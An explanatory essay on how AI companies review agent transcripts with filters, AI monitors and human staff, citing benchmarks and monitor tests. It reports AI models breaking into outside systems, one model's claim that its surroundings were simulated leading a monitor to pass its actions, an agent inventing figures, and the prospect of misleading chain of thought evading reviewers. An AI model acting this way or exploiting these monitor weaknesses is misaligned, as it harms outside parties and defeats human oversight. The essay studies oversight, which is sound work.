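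Working out what went wrong takes even longer than reading. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours finding the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. At that speed, people would have needed about 2,100 working years to get through the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's widest search.

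### Filter, model, person

Companies review logs in stages. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read the company's coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). For larger volumes of logs, a filter that needs little computing power, such as a search for web addresses, runs before the model.

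Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and 100 of them contain a serious failure.

| Stage | Failures kept | Sound transcripts kept |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 |
| The filter keeps 90% of failures and 2% of sound transcripts | 90 | 19,998 |
| The model keeps 80% and 1% of those | 72 | 200 |
| People confirm 75% and 2% of those | 54 | 4 |

The company finds 54 of the 100 failures, and its staff read only 272 transcripts. Of the other 46, the filter misses 10, the model 18 and the staff 18. Hiring more staff for the last stage could recover at most 18 of the missed failures.

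The early stages also raise the share of transcripts that contain a failure from one in 10,000 to about one in four by the time people read them. This may help people miss fewer failures, since radiologists missed far fewer cancers when cancer was common. A less selective model would reduce this benefit. If it kept 90% of the failures and 10% of the sound transcripts, people would have to read nearly 2,100 transcripts, and only about one in 26 would contain a failure.

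Multiplying the three rates gives the share of failures the whole pipeline finds only if the company measured each rate on failures that the earlier stages had passed on. Suppose the company tests each stage separately on the same failures, and every stage recognises only the same blatant half. Each stage scores 50%, and multiplying the scores gives 12.5%, but the whole pipeline finds 50%. To avoid this mistake, the company can plant failures at the start and count how many the people at the end confirm.

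AI companies haven't published that number. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, finds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, but this isn't very informative if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies also publish how many planted attacks their human reviewers escalate and how long detection takes.

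### Locating the error in a run

Much of the published evidence on AI reviewers comes from benchmarks in which they must locate errors. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built one such benchmark, Who&When, from their 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The AI reviewer must name the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The highest accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

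*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that requires identifying both the location and the type of an error.

Newer models do better on Who&When. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods, including the three from 2025, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the methods found the right step in 30–36% of runs. The newer model probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the tests may have differed in other ways.

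The same methods found the step with the decisive error in only 3–13% of the 1,140 failed runs in LongRCA Bench itself. These runs average 156 recorded steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and the decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but not the lodging cost.

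The researchers' own method reached 24%. It summarises the log in segments, picks out suspicious steps and retrieves their original text. It then checks whether the error was already in the instructions that one agent gave another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not among the strongest models of 2026, so a stronger model might score higher.

People often disagree about the decisive step too. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. This makes the AI reviewer's 24% look less poor, but the comparison is rough because experts settled the disagreements before the researchers scored any AI reviewer. The researchers also excluded 60 of the 1,200 runs, some because nobody could resolve the ambiguity.

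Who&When and LongRCA Bench contain only failed runs, so they test whether an AI reviewer can explain a failure, not whether it can detect one. A reviewer that points to the wrong step may still direct a person to the right transcript, but neither benchmark measures how often it would flag a run that had not failed.

### False alarms

TRAIL gives some information about false alarms because its runs include many steps without errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) uses TRAIL to compare two ways of having GPT-5.4 review a run. In one, the model read the whole run at once. In the other, it judged each step separately, with further checks for patterns across the run.

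| How GPT-5.4 reviewed the run | Flagged steps with a real error, research tasks | Flagged steps with a real error, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 29% | 7% |
| Step by step, with checks across the run | 82% | 86% |

Across TRAIL, 575 of the 1,987 steps contain an error, so someone who flagged steps at random would be right about 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 seems to have done no better than that when it read whole runs, though the share of faulty steps may differ between the two kinds of task. Some runs, including 23% of the programming ones, were too long for it to read.

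The step-by-step method also scored 62% and 64% on the measure where the best model had scored 11% a year earlier. But both measures count only the errors the reviewer reported. A method that flagged one glaring error in each run and ignored the rest would score very well. Only the paper's third measure, an F1 score for naming the types of error, penalises missed errors. The gain there was much smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 on programming tasks. The researchers were testing their own method, and they work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools.

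One example shows why a reviewer needs to check both the single steps and the run as a whole. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. People had marked four errors in this run: the invented figures, a badly formed command, a poor search and repeated useless attempts. The judgements of single steps caught only the first two, while the checks across the run caught all but the command.

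### People working with an AI reviewer

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether people review code better with help from CriticGPT, a model it had trained to write critiques of code, partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. People who used CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. Most of the programs were short, so a person could check each reported bug fairly quickly. Checking a claim about what a system did over several hours is much harder.

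Help from an AI reviewer can also narrow people's attention, as it did for the developers in the earlier experiment who started from an automatic review. A company could limit this effect by having people judge some transcripts before seeing what the AI flagged.

The people who annotated runs for LongRCA Bench used model-written summaries to find their way around each run. The summaries contained no opinion on the cause of the failure, and the annotators had to base their verdicts on the original text. Such a summary should influence people less than a finished verdict would, though it can still mislead them if it leaves out the crucial step.

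### Anthropic's test of its own monitor

In July, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. It then tested whether its offline monitor would have flagged the transcripts. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read finished transcripts and flag suspicious actions, and a further stage filters the flags. Anthropic built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it is also supposed to catch unusually reckless actions.

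| Model in the incident | What the monitor flagged | Would it have caught the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions, or about 50% without the chain of thought | Probably not |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions during the attack | Yes |
| Research model | The model's own statements about the harm, but no tool calls or results | Yes, but probably only because of those statements |

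Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted. Anthropic then removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The actions alone contained enough evidence to raise an alarm, but the monitor missed it more often when it also saw the model's explanation.

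Anthropic's human reviewers had largely accepted the same explanation in July. If the company had used this monitor to check their conclusion, the matching result would have looked like confirmation. The monitor failed even though, according to Anthropic, the models did not try to hide evidence in these incidents. A model that wrote its chain of thought to mislead a reviewer might be even harder to catch.

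Removing the chain of thought from every transcript would sometimes remove evidence the monitor needs. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if the model hadn't noticed the harm and described it in its chain of thought. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to detect from the rest of that transcript.

A company could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigate whatever either version flags. On Anthropic's results, this would have caught all three incidents. When the two versions disagree, as they did about Mythos 5, that is a good reason for a person to look. But Anthropic tested the monitor only on transcripts of real break-ins and doesn't say how often the version without the chain of thought would flag ordinary hacking tests, in which permitted commands also look like an attack.

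The same investigation shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Anthropic also tried the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, and these would have blocked all three runs. However, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and they flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet. They would presumably flag a harmless test just as quickly. Anthropic doesn't use them in its hacking tests because they flag too much.

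A monitor with a different purpose also did poorly on the research model's run. The automatic mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor is instructed not to block. A company that runs several monitors therefore can't assume they will miss different things.

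### Would an alarm have prevented the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the break-in, when it already knew what the agents had done, and gives no false-alarm rate with the claim.

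The estimate is plausible in one respect, because OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff. It mostly didn't cover research tests, such as the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face. Even a mediocre AI reviewer is an improvement where nobody read the logs before. Anthropic has likewise extended its offline monitoring to most of its other internal use of agents.

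An earlier alarm might still not have prevented the break-in, because the alert on 27 June did not stop the test, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It sends the most severe alerts at any hour. If the teams that receive one can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

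Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. But each false alarm could now interrupt research, which may tempt people to dismiss alerts too quickly. When METR and Redwood Research tried out a review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026, they identified gaps, and they had not verified the company's fixes by the time they published a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

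### What people still have to check

AI reviewers help most with failures that a person would recognise immediately but would never get round to opening the transcript to find. Deleted files, skipped approvals and attacks on outside systems may often be examples. AI reviewers help much less with types of failure that the people who wrote their instructions never thought of. Asking them an open-ended question such as "is anything wrong here?" may turn up some of these failures, but a person still has to judge whether an unfamiliar finding matters.

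People also have to examine transcripts that the AI reviewer rejected. In the example with a million transcripts, 28 failures never reach a person. If staff drew 300 of the unread transcripts at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. If they drew the 300 from transcripts that the filter passed and the model rejected, the chance would be about 24%, because failures are more concentrated there. That sample couldn't include the 10 failures that the filter dropped, so the company should also plant failures that contain none of the signs the filter looks for.

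Some verdicts depend on evidence outside the log. The experts who annotated Who&When sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to decide whether it had made a mistake, because the information it needed might never have been there. An AI reviewer that can read only the log can't tell, but a company could give it access to the websites, or to a bank statement in the case of the refund agent. People would still have to check where that evidence came from.

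Using another developer's model as the reviewer may help if models from the same company tend to accept the same explanations. But it may help less than expected, because programs written by different companies' models often failed on the same inputs. The company can test this by giving both AI reviewers the same planted failures, including some that the agent explains with a convincing but false excuse, and counting how many both miss.
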